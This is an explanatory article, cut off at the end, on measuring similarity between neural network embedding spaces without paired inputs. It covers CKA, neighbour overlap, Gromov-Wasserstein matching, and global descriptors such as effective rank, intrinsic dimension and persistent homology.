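# Comparing representation spaces without paired examples

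## Why do the usual similarity measures need paired examples?

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers called vectors, which are its internal representations of that input. Some models, such as text embedding models, exist only to produce these vectors. A text embedding model maps each passage to several hundred numbers so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors, which lets search software find related passages. The set of vectors that a model assigns to its inputs is its representation space, or embedding space, and one can picture it as a cloud of points.

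Researchers compare these clouds to learn whether two networks trained from different random starting points organise their inputs alike, what changes as models grow, or how an artificial network relates to brain recordings. The standard tools assume that both models have processed the same inputs, so that every point in one cloud has a known partner in the other. Comparison is much harder when the partners are unknown or don't exist. Separate methods that draw on geometry, topology and optimal transport deal with those cases.

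### Rows, columns and arbitrary coordinates

Feeding *n* inputs to a model and stacking the output vectors gives a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *d* columns. Row *i* is the vector for input *i*, and each column corresponds to one coordinate, often a single neuron. A second model gives a matrix *Y* with *n* rows and possibly a different number of columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices, both computed from the same inputs, and returns a number.

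Subtracting *Y* from *X* is not a reliable way to compare two representations, even when they have equal width. The inputs are the same, but Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that there is "no direct correspondence between the neurons". If a layer's neurons are renumbered and the next layer is rewired to match, the network computes the same outputs, but the difference between the layer's old and new matrices is large. The same problem appears in embedding models in everyday use. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the vectors that two models gave to the same text. For the models Granite and GTR, the average was −0.03, about what one would expect from unrelated directions.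 Three models built on the same older network, BERT, scored between 0.38 and 0.68 with one another, perhaps because they inherit some of their coordinates from it.

We therefore have to decide which differences a useful measure should ignore. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for ignoring rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. Rotations and reflections, which include renumbering the neurons, are isometries: one-to-one maps between two spaces that preserve every distance. They therefore don't change how the points in the cloud are arranged relative to each other. Ignoring more than this is risky. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a measure ignores every invertible linear map (which may stretch some directions and squash others), it gives the same score to any two representations whose *n* rows are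 linearly independent. The rows can be linearly independent whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, which is true of many layers.

### Three measures that work row by row

Comparing relations between inputs avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates. We compute how similar every input is to every other within each model, then compare the two resulting tables. If we use dot products as the similarity, the first model's table is *XX*ᵀ. It has *n* rows and *n* columns regardless of the model's width, and rotating the cloud of points does not change it.

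Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the best-known measure of this kind. Subtract from each column its mean, so that both clouds sit around the origin, and then compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}.$$

‖·‖ with the subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries. The denominator removes the effect of scale, so the score runs from 0 to 1. This is the linear version; others replace the dot product with a different similarity function. Kornblith and colleagues tested it on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this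 was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. With canonical correlation analysis, an older method whose score doesn't change under any invertible linear map, it was the corresponding layer at most 10.6% of the time.

Representational similarity analysis came to machine learning from neuroscience. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the method fills each table with dissimilarities and then takes the rank correlation between the two tables, so only the order of the dissimilarities matters.

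Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is more local. For each input *i*, list its *k* nearest neighbours in the first model, N_A(*i*), and in the second, N_B(*i*), and average the share of names that appear on both lists:

$$\mathrm{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

The score is 1 when every input keeps all its neighbours and 0 when none keeps any. It depends on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far away they are (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) preferred it to CKA for comparing vision and language models. They did so because CKA also counts how similarly a model represents unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they doubted that this similarity mattered.

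A vision model and a language model cannot take the same input, so Huh and colleagues gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. The inputs therefore only have to correspond, not be identical. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines each sample as a pair of corresponding inputs, one for each model. Someone still has to pair the inputs, and for the Wikipedia data, the people who wrote the captions had already done so.

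### What a shuffle does

All three are point-wise measures, which compute a similarity score from known pairs. To see how much the score depends on the pairing, suppose two models each assign a single number to four inputs.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The two columns contain the same four points on a line, at −3, −1, 0 and 4, so the six distances between points are also the same (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7). If model B had given each input the same number as model A, all three scores would be 1. But the models assign these numbers to the inputs differently, so CKA is 1/676, or about 0.001, and the rank correlation of the distances is −0.77. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap at *k* = 1 is 0.

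The same holds for matrices of any size. Reordering the rows of *Y* rearranges the entries of *YY*ᵀ without changing their values. CKA compares the two tables entry by entry, so its score can change. Any quantity that depends only on the cloud of points, such as the list of distances or the eigenvalues of *YY*ᵀ, stays the same.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use the shuffle to correct similarity scores for chance. They keep one matrix fixed, shuffle the rows of the other 200 times, and record the range of scores that arise when the rows are unrelated. They then reset the zero of the scale to a high point in that range, because chance scores are not zero. For neighbour overlap, the expected chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs but one third in the toy case, where the shuffle shown happens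 to be a bad one. For CKA, the chance level grows roughly as *d*/*n*, the ratio of model width to number of inputs, so wide models on few inputs can look similar on noise alone. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models, *d*/*n* went up to 8. A shuffle "destroys" a point-wise score in the sense that it lowers the score to the chance level on average.

### When the partners are missing

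In some settings the row labels are missing. Someone with one set of word vectors for English and another for Finnish, each learned from separate text, may want to use the geometry to build a dictionary, so a method that needs the dictionary first is of little use. Jha and colleagues consider a stolen database of text embeddings. The thief has the vectors but not the documents, does not know which model made them, and cannot send that model any queries. In biology, sequencing a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell, so a laboratory that wants a second kind of measurement often has to take it from other cells. Two hospitals may each hold patient records that the law forbids them to pool. In *Log-Euclidean Signatures for Intrinsic Distances Between Unaligned Datasets*, Shnitzer, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) compare datasets without paired examples, including single-cell data. They write that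 alignment of the data "may be expensive or impossible to obtain".

In some of these cases, each point has a true partner but the record of the pairing is lost, as when two models have embedded the same documents and someone has scrambled the order. In others, such as the cells, the two clouds come from different individuals, so no correct pairing exists, and one can only ask whether the clouds look like samples from spaces of the same form. Jha and colleagues observe that most methods for matching embeddings assume the same or heavily overlapping inputs on both sides, which they think is unrealistic for a stolen database.

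A point-wise measure can compare two models trained on entirely different data, as long as both can process a common test set. The hospitals could each run their model on the same public records and exchange only the vectors, though the result would then apply to records like the public ones, not necessarily to their own. The test set need not be large. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image–caption pairs for their comparison across modalities. When both models can run on common inputs, a paired comparison is the better first step because it answers a more specific question than any comparison of whole clouds can, and it usually takes less computation.

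### Three things that "aligned" can mean

The toy models A and B are perfectly aligned in one sense and hardly aligned in another. Researchers use "aligned" for at least three claims, and treating evidence for one as evidence for another causes much confusion.

One claim is that the spaces have the same shape, meaning that some isometry, perhaps followed by a change of scale, maps one point cloud onto the other, regardless of which point lands on which. Models A and B meet this condition.

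A stronger claim is that the isometry maps each input's point in one model to the same input's point in the other. A CKA score of exactly 1 means this is true, again up to scale. It is not true of models A and B, so their spaces can't be used interchangeably. For example, a rule that selects inputs whose number is positive selects input 4 in model A and input 2 in model B.

The remaining claim is that the same information can be read out of both spaces. Researchers often test this by model stitching, in which they join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connector and check whether the combined network still does its task well. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that the test has to succeed in both directions, because a connector can map from an earlier layer to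 one that discards information, but not back.

If two spaces put the same things in the same places, up to a rotation and a change of scale, a reader can get the same information from both by undoing those changes. But two spaces can hold the same information without having the same geometry. Stretching one axis of a cloud tenfold may greatly change the distances and neighbours, yet a linear reader can still recover the same information by dividing that axis by ten. Almudévar and Ortega prove a more general version of this one-way relation. Representations that contain the same information about the input are equivalent for every task computable from it, but representations that are equivalent for a single task may differ in which irrelevant details they discard. They also stress that equivalence depends on the reader, because spaces that differ for a linear reader may be interchangeable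 for a more flexible one.

Huh and colleagues define representational alignment as the similarity of the similarity structures that two representations induce. The formulas for it don't involve a model's goals or values, whereas "alignment" in AI safety usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Two models could represent nearly the same sentences as similar and still respond very differently when someone asks them for help with a crime.

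### Looking for the pairing itself

If the partners are missing, the direct remedy is to search for them. Suppose both clouds have *n* points. Write *P* for the table of distances within the first cloud and *Q* for the table within the second. A candidate pairing σ sends point *i* of the first cloud to point σ(*i*) of the second, and a good one should make the distances agree:

$$\min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{i,j}\bigl(P_{ij}-Q_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}\bigr)^2.$$

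Two sets of *n* points can be paired in *n*! ways. The four toy points have 24 pairings, so we can quickly try them all and find the one with zero error. Twenty points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, and for a thousand points the number of pairings has 2,568 digits.

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. When two networks have processed the same inputs, the number of ways to match their neurons is factorial, yet Williams and colleagues match them with a standard algorithm whose running time grows only as the cube of the number of neurons. This works because each neuron has a profile of responses to the shared inputs. We can therefore measure the mismatch between neuron *a* and neuron *b* before matching any others, and the total mismatch is the sum over the matched pairs. This is called a linear assignment problem. Points in unpaired clouds have no such profile. We know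 only each point's distances to the other points in its own cloud, so whether *i* should go with *k* depends on where *j* goes, and we have to measure mismatch for two matches at a time.

That makes it a quadratic assignment problem. When we multiply out the square in the formula above, the sums of *P*² and *Q*² are the same for every pairing, so minimising the error means maximising the sum of the products *P*ᵢⱼ *Q*σ(i)σ(j). The general problem, with arbitrary tables of numbers, goes back to the economists Koopmans and Beckmann, who wanted to place factories at sites when the cost depends on the traffic between each pair of factories and the distance between their sites. It is NP-hard: an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. *A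 Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) gives an example from this family that can be written directly as a quadratic assignment problem. It is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of roads allows a round trip through every town exactly once.

A strict pairing also requires clouds of equal size. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance relaxes this by allowing soft matchings. Give each of the *n* points in the first cloud a weight of 1/*n*, and each of the *m* points in the second a weight of 1/*m*. A coupling π is a table that records how to move the weight of the first cloud onto the second: the entry πᵢₖ is the amount that goes from point *i* to point *k*. No entry may be negative, each row must add up to the weight of its point in the first cloud, and each column to the weight of its point in the second. A point may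 thus split its weight among several partners. The distance is the smallest mismatch that any coupling achieves,

$$\mathrm{GW}_p=\frac12\,\min_{\pi}\Bigl(\sum_{i,j,k,l}|P_{ij}-Q_{kl}|^p\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

where *p* is usually 1 or 2, and larger values put more emphasis on the worst discrepancies. Each term takes a pair of points *i* and *j* in the first cloud and a pair *k* and *l* in the second, and charges for the difference between the two distances in proportion to the weight that goes from *i* to *k* and from *j* to *l*.

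The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the toy models is zero, while their CKA is about 0.001. This distance tests whether two spaces have the same shape. It is zero exactly when an isometry maps one weighted cloud of points onto the other, but it doesn't show whether the best coupling is the true pairing. If the four points were at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the cloud would be its own mirror image, and two different pairings would fit perfectly.

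Softening the matching helps less here than in ordinary optimal transport. Ordinary optimal transport relaxes linear assignment in a similar way, as *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2024) explains, but the result is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. The Gromov-Wasserstein objective stays quadratic and non-convex, so a search can settle on a solution that no small change improves but that is still not the best. The distance's resemblance to quadratic assignment does not prove that it is NP-hard, although papers had long called it NP-hard on that ground. A restricted or altered version of a hard problem can be easy. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026) gives an example from a neighbouring problem, which is to match two graphs so that the largest change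 in any distance is as small as possible. This is hard even for quite simple trees, but there is a fast algorithm when one of the graphs is a single path.

The same paper gives what its authors believe is the first correct proof that Gromov-Wasserstein distance is NP-hard to compute. The proof covers every *p* from 1 upwards and holds even when both spaces are plain graphs with equally many, equally weighted points. Soh independently found a more elementary argument for *p* = 2. It constructs distances for which some strict pairing is always among the best couplings, so splitting weights gives no advantage, and then encodes a round-trip problem in those distances.

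These are worst-case results, and real embeddings may well be easier to match. Common solvers find local or approximate solutions, generally without a guarantee that they are optimal. Methods based on semidefinite programming often find the true optimum and can certify it, but they need considerably more computation. Some researchers accept these limitations and try to recover the missing pairs from geometry. Others leave the matching unsolved and compare global descriptors, which are numbers or curves computed from each cloud alone. These descriptors do not depend on the order of the points, like the six distances in the toy example.

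## What can be measured about one embedding space on its own?

Researchers have borrowed global descriptors from signal processing, ecology and topology. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) combines fifteen kinds of descriptor in one method, Unified Topological Signatures (UTS), and computes them for 27 text embedding models on 11 document collections. Its results indicate typical values.

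In their standard forms, all the descriptors below stay the same when the cloud rotates. They differ in how they respond to other changes, such as moving the whole cloud, rescaling it, or placing it in a space with more dimensions. The change in dimension matters because two models often produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions.

### Variance along the axes

When the columns of *X* are centred, as for CKA, the covariance matrix is *X*ᵀ*X*/*n*. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the points along their principal axes. The first axis is the direction in which the points spread most, the second is the widest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Rotating the points turns the axes but does not change the variances. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share of the total variance, *p*ⱼ, which also stays the same when the points are rescaled.

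Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j}p_j\log p_j\Bigr).$$

The effective rank is a soft count of the directions a cloud uses. A cloud that spreads equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others has an effective rank of *k*. If the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log 4 ≈ 1.04, and the effective rank is e^1.04 ≈ 2.83, which is below 3 because the cloud uses its three directions unevenly. Roy and Vetterli proved in *The Effective Rank* (2007) that the value always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which counts every direction with any variance. For two strongly correlated variables, the ordinary rank is 2, while the effective rank is slightly above 1.

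Effective rank is computed in two ways. Roy and Vetterli defined it for the singular values of any matrix, and the singular values of the centred *X* are proportional to the square roots of the λⱼ. *RankMe* (2022) uses the singular values of the embedding matrix itself, while Rottach and colleagues use the covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the cloud in the example would score 2.96 instead of 2.83. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports both versions for video models, but rescales every coordinate to the same variance before computing the covariance version. The result then depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the embeddings can change it. Effective ranks from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers computed them the same way.

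A close relative, the participation ratio, replaces the entropy with a sum of squares:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

Like the effective rank, the participation ratio runs from 1 to *d*. For the shares 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it is 2.67. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two measures can disagree when the eigenvalues have a heavy tail, because the effective rank uses entropy, which is more sensitive to the tail. For example, if one direction holds half the variance and a thousand others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank is about 63.

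IsoScore, which Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) introduced in *IsoScore*, measures how evenly a cloud fills the space available to it. The recipe is to rotate the cloud onto its principal axes, list the *d* variances, scale that list to length √*d*, measure its distance from a list of *d* ones, and convert the distance to a score between 0 (a line) and 1 (equal variance in every direction). The published formula is long, but it simplifies to

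$$\mathrm{IsoScore}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}.$$

IsoScore is the participation ratio expressed as a fraction of the width. In three dimensions, the example cloud scores 0.83. If we put the same cloud into a 768-dimensional space and leave the other 765 directions empty, the distances between points don't change and the effective rank is still 2.83, but IsoScore falls to 0.002. A difference in IsoScore between two models of different widths may therefore reflect the width alone.

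UTS also includes the PCA dimension, a cruder measure that counts the eigenvalues at least half as large as the largest. A small change in an eigenvalue near that threshold can change the count. For example, eigenvalue shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 3, but 0.5, 0.26 and 0.24 give 2.

### Distances to the nearest neighbours

Covariance describes the straight directions in which a cloud of points extends. A rolled-up sheet of paper extends in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the sheet.

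The TwoNN estimator, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needs only two distances per point: *r*₁ to the nearest neighbour and *r*₂ to the second nearest. Suppose the points lie on an *m*-dimensional surface and their density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius *r*₂. Since the volume of a ball grows as the *m*-th power of its radius, the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds a given value *t* with probability

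$$\Pr(\mu>t)=t^{-m}.$$

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour at least twice as far away as the nearest. On a plane a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line through the origin with slope *m*. For each observed ratio, the estimator plots minus the logarithm of the fraction of points with a larger ratio against the logarithm of the ratio, then fits that line. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few isolated points can tilt the fitted line.

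Density cancels out of the formula, so points may be crowded in some places and sparse in others, as long as the density changes little between neighbours. Scale also cancels out. On 2,500 points, the estimator returned 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined to remove the edges, and 2.01 for a two-dimensional Swiss roll. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, it returned 22.16 when the largest ratios were discarded and 6.05 when they were kept.

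There is some disagreement about whether the estimate is too high or too low. Facco and colleagues found that it overestimates the dimension of Gaussian clouds and of cubes with ordinary edges. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) reports that it underestimates the known dimension of synthetic data, and adds that this seems to be well known. I would not read much into the absolute value, though the difference between two spaces of similar size may still be informative. Noise is also a problem, because if a flat sheet has a little thickness in many other directions, a dense sample picks up the thickness and the estimate rises. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) uses ratios of distances to more distant neighbours, which makes the estimate less sensitive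 to noise and shows how it changes with scale.

Intrinsic dimension and the covariance measures can give very different answers without either being wrong. Rudman and colleagues took three two-dimensional Gaussian clouds in which the variance along one axis was 1, 3 or 75 times that along the other. A neighbour-based estimator older than TwoNN gave a dimension of 2 for all three, while the dimension count used to compute IsoScore was 2.00, 1.61 and 1.03. Stretching a cloud along one axis changes how its variance is distributed, but not how many coordinates it takes to locate a point in it. Across the spaces that Rottach and colleagues measured, TwoNN averages 20 and effective rank averages 815. One reading is that text embeddings lie near a surface of a few dozen dimensions that bends through hundreds of directions.

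### All the pairs at once

The simplest summary of all pairs is their average cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, which is what UTS uses, it reduces to something simpler still:

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}x_i^{\top}x_j=\|\bar x\|^2,$$

where *x̄* is the average vector. Mean similarity is thus the squared distance from the origin to the centre of the cloud. Because the points all lie on a sphere of radius 1, it also fixes their total variance, which is 1 − *s̄*. A high value means that the points crowd into a small part of the sphere, and so Rottach and colleagues treat it as a measure of density.

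Earlier work often used mean cosine similarity to measure isotropy, meaning equal variance in all directions, and concluded from high values that language models' vectors lie in a narrow cone. Rudman and colleagues object that isotropy is a property of the covariance matrix, which does not depend on the mean. A round cloud far from the origin has a mean cosine near 1, and subtracting the mean brings it to about 0 without changing the cloud's shape. This matters in practice because they found coordinates of the mean vector as large as 198 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

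Uniformity gives more weight to close pairs:

$$U=\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}e^{-t\|x_i-x_j\|^2}\Bigr),\qquad t>0.$$

The score is 0 if all the points coincide and becomes more negative as they spread out. Points scattered evenly over a sphere in a space of many dimensions score about −2*t*, because two random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular vectors of length 1 are at a squared distance of 2.

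Averages of this kind flatten out as variety grows. If a dataset consists of *k* equal groups, with similarity 1 inside a group and 0 between groups, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/*k*: 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, would be 2, 4 and 8. It adapts a measure that ecologists use for the effective number of species. Write *K* for the table of similarities between all pairs of items, with 1 on the diagonal, and λᵢ for the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. Then

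$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The Vendi score is *n* if all *n* items are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are identical. Friedman and Dieng point out that it is the effective rank of *K*. When the similarity is a dot product, *K*/*n* has the same nonzero eigenvalues as *X*ᵀ*X*/*n*, so for unit vectors the cosine Vendi score is the effective rank of the covariance matrix computed without subtracting the mean.

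That identity lets us check published numbers. Rottach and colleagues report cosine Vendi scores between 1.01 and 1.44, but effective ranks of at least 60. One of their spaces has a mean similarity of 0.008. Subtracting the mean changes almost nothing when the mean similarity is that close to 0, so the Vendi score for that space should be near 60 or higher. They probably used a different similarity function or calculation for their Vendi scores.

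Spread and magnitude also behave like an effective number of points, but they start from distances. Willerton (2012), in *Spread*, converts each distance *D*(*x*, *y*) into a similarity e^(−*D*), which is 1 for coincident points and close to 0 for distant ones. For each point he adds up its similarities to all the points, itself included, and takes the reciprocal. The spread is the sum of these reciprocals:

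$$E_0=\sum_x\frac{1}{\sum_y e^{-D(x,y)}}.$$

A point with many close neighbours adds little to the spread. Two points have a spread of 1.05 at distance 0.1, 2/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 1.46 at distance 1, and almost exactly 2 at distance 10. Unlike measures based on shares of variance, spread depends on the unit of length, and one can plot how it changes as the cloud expands.

Magnitude assigns each point a weight *w*ₓ such that, at every point *y*, the weighted similarities add up to 1:

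$$\sum_x w_x e^{-D(x,y)}=1,\qquad \mathrm{Mag}=\sum_x w_x.$$

For two points, magnitude equals spread. For points in ordinary Euclidean space, magnitude always exists and is never smaller than the spread. The two measures don't always distinguish the same spaces. Willerton shows that any two tree-shaped networks with the same number of nodes have the same magnitude at every scale, so magnitude can't distinguish a long chain from a star of the same size, but their spreads differ.

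UTS computes the area under the curve of magnitude against scale. It also computes the magnitude dimension, the rate at which log magnitude grows with log scale. The formal definition takes the limit as the scale goes to infinity, but that limit is zero for any finite cloud because the magnitude levels off at *n* once all points are far apart. A practical estimate therefore has to use the middle of the curve. Willerton illustrates this for spread with millions of points arranged in a square. They resemble a single point at small scales, a two-dimensional square at medium scales and a set of isolated points at large scales.

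### Components and loops

Persistent homology records how the pieces of a point cloud join up, and which holes they enclose, at coarser and coarser scales. A ball grows around every point, all at the same rate. When two balls touch, an edge joins their centres. When edges join all three pairs among three points, the triangle is filled in, and the same rule applies to tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The result at each stage is a Vietoris–Rips complex.

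At first, every point is a separate component. Each time an edge connects two components, they merge and one of them disappears. A loop appears when a chain of edges closes around an empty region, and disappears when triangles fill that region. Higher dimensions also have enclosed cavities. A feature's birth is the distance between points at which it appears, its death is the distance at which it disappears, and its lifetime is the difference. Long-lived features are more likely to reflect the shape of the data, while short-lived ones may be accidents of sampling.

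The toy models A and B from the previous section both have points at −3, −1, 0 and 4. The gaps between neighbours are 2, 1 and 4, so components merge at distances 1, 2 and 4, until one remains. The points lie on a line, so there are no loops. The two models therefore have the same record. *Unsupervised Geometric and Topological Approaches for Cross-Lingual Sentence Representation and Comparison* (Meirom and Bobrowski, 2022) gives an example with a loop, using the word vectors for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" projected onto a plane. "Man" and "woman" merge at a distance of about 3.3. At about 7 the four words form a ring, which fills in at about 8.

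A large cloud produces thousands of lifetimes, so UTS condenses them:

- The mean lifetime is the average of death minus birth, and the mean midlife is the average of the midpoint between birth and death.
- Persistence entropy is −Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is each feature's share of the total lifetime. It is highest when all lifetimes are equal. For the toy cloud the shares are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the entropy is 0.96, against a maximum of 1.10 for three features.
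- The Euler characteristic is the number of components minus the number of loops plus the number of cavities, and so on with alternating signs.
- The persistent homology dimension describes how lifetimes shrink as the sample grows. Raise each lifetime to a power α, add up the results, and find the smallest α for which the sum stays bounded however many points one takes. With *n* points spread over a square, the typical gap is about 1/√*n*, so the sum behaves like *n*^(1−α/2) and the dimension is 2.

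Some of these statistics carry less information than they appear to. Connected components are all born at 0, so their midlife is exactly half their lifetime. In the figures that Rottach and colleagues report, the minimum, average and maximum midlife are each half the corresponding lifetime, up to rounding. This suggests that they counted only components, in which case midlife adds no information to lifetime. The highest entropy they report, 14.28, is also very close to log₂ 19,999 ≈ 14.29, the maximum possible for the component lifetimes of 20,000 points, which is the largest sample they used for this measure.

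The Geometry Score is an early method for comparing two unpaired datasets in this way. In *Geometry Score*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) used it to check whether images from a generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator, had the same structure as the real images the network had learned from. No generated image has a true counterpart among the real ones, so the comparison has to be between the two sets as wholes.

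Growing balls around every image would be too expensive. Their algorithm picks 64 images at random as landmarks and builds the complex on those alone. The other images act as witnesses: a set of landmarks joins up if some image has no other landmark closer to it, within a tolerance that gradually increases. While the tolerance grows, the algorithm records what fraction of the time the complex has no loop, one loop, two loops and so on. After 10,000 repetitions with new landmarks, the average fractions, *M*(*i*) for *i* loops, form a probability distribution. The score is the squared difference between the distributions of the two datasets:

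$$\mathrm{GeomScore}=\sum_i\bigl(M_1(i)-M_2(i)\bigr)^2.$$

The method found the right number of holes in simple two-dimensional shapes almost every time. On photographs of celebrities, a well-designed generator nearly reproduced the distribution of the real images. For a deliberately weakened generator, the most likely number of loops was zero, and visual inspection confirmed that its faces had little variety. Each repetition took about 0.9 seconds on a laptop, and one dataset took about two and a half hours.

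Khrulkov and Oseledets advise using the Geometry Score alongside other measures, because it depends only on topology. For example, adding the same constant to every pixel may ruin the images but leaves the score unchanged. The score also counts only loops. *Topology Distance* (2020) reports that the Geometry Score separates one Gaussian cloud from a mixture of two less clearly than the paper's own method does. This is expected because the two differ in their number of components and neither has a real loop. *GeomCA* (2021) criticises the score's reliance on repeated subsampling and instead compares graphs built on all the points.

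### Joining the descriptors in one signature

Each descriptor stays the same under some changes to a point cloud. The table shows which of three changes affect each of the main descriptors. Spread, magnitude and lifetimes here use Euclidean distance.

| Descriptor | Moving the cloud | Rescaling it | Adding empty dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (covariance) | same | same | same |
| IsoScore | same | same | changes |
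| TwoNN dimension | same | same | same |
| Mean cosine similarity | changes | same | same |
| Vendi score (cosine) | changes | same | same |
| Uniformity | same | changes | same |
| Spread, magnitude | same | changes | same |
| Mean lifetime | same | changes | same |
| Persistence entropy | same | same | same |

UTS first scales every vector to length 1 to remove arbitrary differences of scale. Rottach and colleagues then compute the descriptors, some with both cosine and Euclidean distance, and add the silhouette score, which measures clustering. For this score, they divide the cloud into groups with a standard algorithm. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the other points in its group and *b* the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is the average of (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*) over all points, and it is close to 1 when the groups are tight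 and far apart.

The values have very different ranges. Effective rank goes up to 2,572 and mean similarity cannot exceed 1, so without an adjustment effective rank would swamp the comparison. UTS divides each descriptor by the largest absolute value observed for it in any of the spaces under study. The resulting list of numbers is the signature of the space. The distance between two spaces is the sum of the absolute differences between their signatures *s* and *s*′:

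$$\mathrm{distance}=\sum_i|s_i-s'_i|.$$

Here is a made-up example with three descriptors, using the maxima from Rottach and colleagues.

| Descriptor | Space 1 | Space 2 | Largest observed | Difference after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 800 | 1,300 | 2,572 | 0.19 |
| TwoNN dimension | 20 | 22 | 37.0 | 0.05 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.989 | 0.40 |

The distance is 0.65, and the last column shows how much each property contributes. The spaces differ mainly in density, somewhat in the number of directions they use, and hardly at all in intrinsic dimension. The distance is a plain sum so that each property has its own term, whereas the cosine of the angle between two signatures would mix the properties together. A CKA score can't be broken down this way either. A low score shows that two tables of similarities differ, but not whether one space is denser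 or flatter than the other.

Each descriptor is divided by its maximum across the collection, so adding one model with an extreme value shrinks the differences between all the others on that descriptor. A distance of 0.65 therefore has no fixed meaning outside the set of spaces that produced it. Dividing by the maximum also weights the descriptors unequally. Persistence entropy never falls below 6.48 in the data, so after division it lies between 0.45 and 1 and can add at most 0.55 to a distance, while mean similarity can add up to 0.99.

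### How much the descriptors overlap

Rottach and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the signatures to find a few combinations of descriptors that account for most of the variation among spaces. Four components explain 91% of the variance. The first consists mostly of measures that depend on pairwise distances, including the homology statistics and spread. The second consists mainly of dimensionality, isotropy and clustering, and the remaining components contain the intrinsic dimension estimates and effective rank.

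The homology statistics correlate strongly with mean similarity, *s̄*. The lifetimes of the components are the lengths of the edges in the shortest network that connects all the points, so they shrink when the points move closer together. Uniformity and spread measure almost the same thing as mean similarity. If most pairs of points are about the same distance apart, as often happens in high dimensions, the average of an exponential is close to the exponential of the average. Uniformity should then be about −2*t*(1 − *s̄*), and spread, with 1 minus the cosine as the distance, should be about e^(1−*s̄*). We can compare these predictions with the reported ranges if we assume *t* = 2. The paper does not state *t*, but its figures fit this value.

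| | Highest similarity | Average | Lowest similarity |
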